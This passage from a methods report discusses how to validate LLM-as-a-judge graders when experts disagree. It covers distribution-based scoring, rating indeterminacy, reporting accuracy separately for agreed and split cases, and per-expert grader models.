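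A benchmark could validate a score for fairness to a dispute by having experts rate whether each report names the main positions and weights them sensibly, then comparing their ratings with the grader's. The experts might still disagree about the weights, but the results would show whether they disagreed about the dispute itself or something else, such as style.

### Scoring against the range of expert views

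When experts remain divided, most studies use the majority verdict as the correct label and discard the split. A grader could instead predict what share of experts would prefer each answer. Suppose ten experts compare two pairs of syntheses, and two graders predict how many experts will prefer the first synthesis in each pair.

| | Experts who prefer the first | Grader X predicts | Grader Y predicts |
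|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Pair 2 | 60% | 100% | 45% |
| Majority verdicts correct | – | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Average squared error | – | 0.085 | 0.0125 |

Grader X does better if graders are scored only on matching the majority of experts, but Grader Y has the lower squared error because it reflects the experts' nearly even split on the second pair. Y would be more useful to a reader who wants to know whether a question is disputed.

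One rater may also consider several verdicts reasonable, a problem that Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Suppose a form asks whether a synthesis describes the magnesium trials fairly, and both an expert and a judge model think either "yes" or "no" is defensible. If the expert tends to choose "yes" when in doubt and the judge tends to choose "no", they will appear to disagree although they hold the same view. The researchers therefore ask raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable, and compare the judge's answers with the share of raters who accept each verdict. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by the usual method, which asks raters for a single verdict, performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the new one.

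*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the work, used simulated ratings to test how many human ratings each item needs. Decisions based on a single rating contradicted those of the whole rater population on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested. Adding an explicit "maybe" option also helped, making one rating per item about as effective as three without that option.

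Scoring against a distribution doesn't always select the better judge. The earlier version also compared five models on whether online comments were toxic. Raters had chosen a single label, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who did not choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. If the share was 30%, the majority method chose a judge that matched people's decisions on 55% of comments, while the best judge matched them on 84%. If the share was zero, the majority method chose the best judge, which matched people on 61%, but a squared-error method chose one that matched them on only 6%. The choice of judge can depend heavily on this assumption, so researchers need to collect all the verdicts that raters would accept.

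The method also needs many experts. If six of ten prefer one synthesis, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so the true share could easily be below half. The result depends on whom the researchers recruit, since a panel drawn mostly from one camp will make that camp's view look dominant. Even a precise estimate measures only how many experts prefer a synthesis, not how well the evidence supports it.

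A simpler improvement is to report the grader's accuracy separately for cases on which experts agree and cases on which they split. *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends grouping results by the uncertainty of the human labels, because a single correlation can hide important errors. In the ScholarQA-CS2 results, for example, the overall agreement of 51.6% includes pairs on which the experts disagreed, so no grader could have matched both. The grader's 38% error rate on the pairs where the experts agreed is easier to interpret.

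Researchers could also try to build a separate grader for each expert or school of thought. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried this with nine experts who had scored business proposals. Without any information about the expert, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, exactly matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. After training on each expert's earlier scores, the model matched exactly between 22% and 46% of the time, depending on the expert.

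Lin and colleagues also tried editing the model's parameters to include each expert's background and stated criteria. Compared with using the background alone, adding the criteria improved the match for only one of the nine experts and worsened it for seven. A stronger model might make better use of the criteria, but the experts may also have described their criteria inaccurately. They wrote the descriptions after scoring the proposals, so some stated reasons may be rationalisations. Collecting reasons at the time of each verdict would give a more reliable record of why experts disagree.
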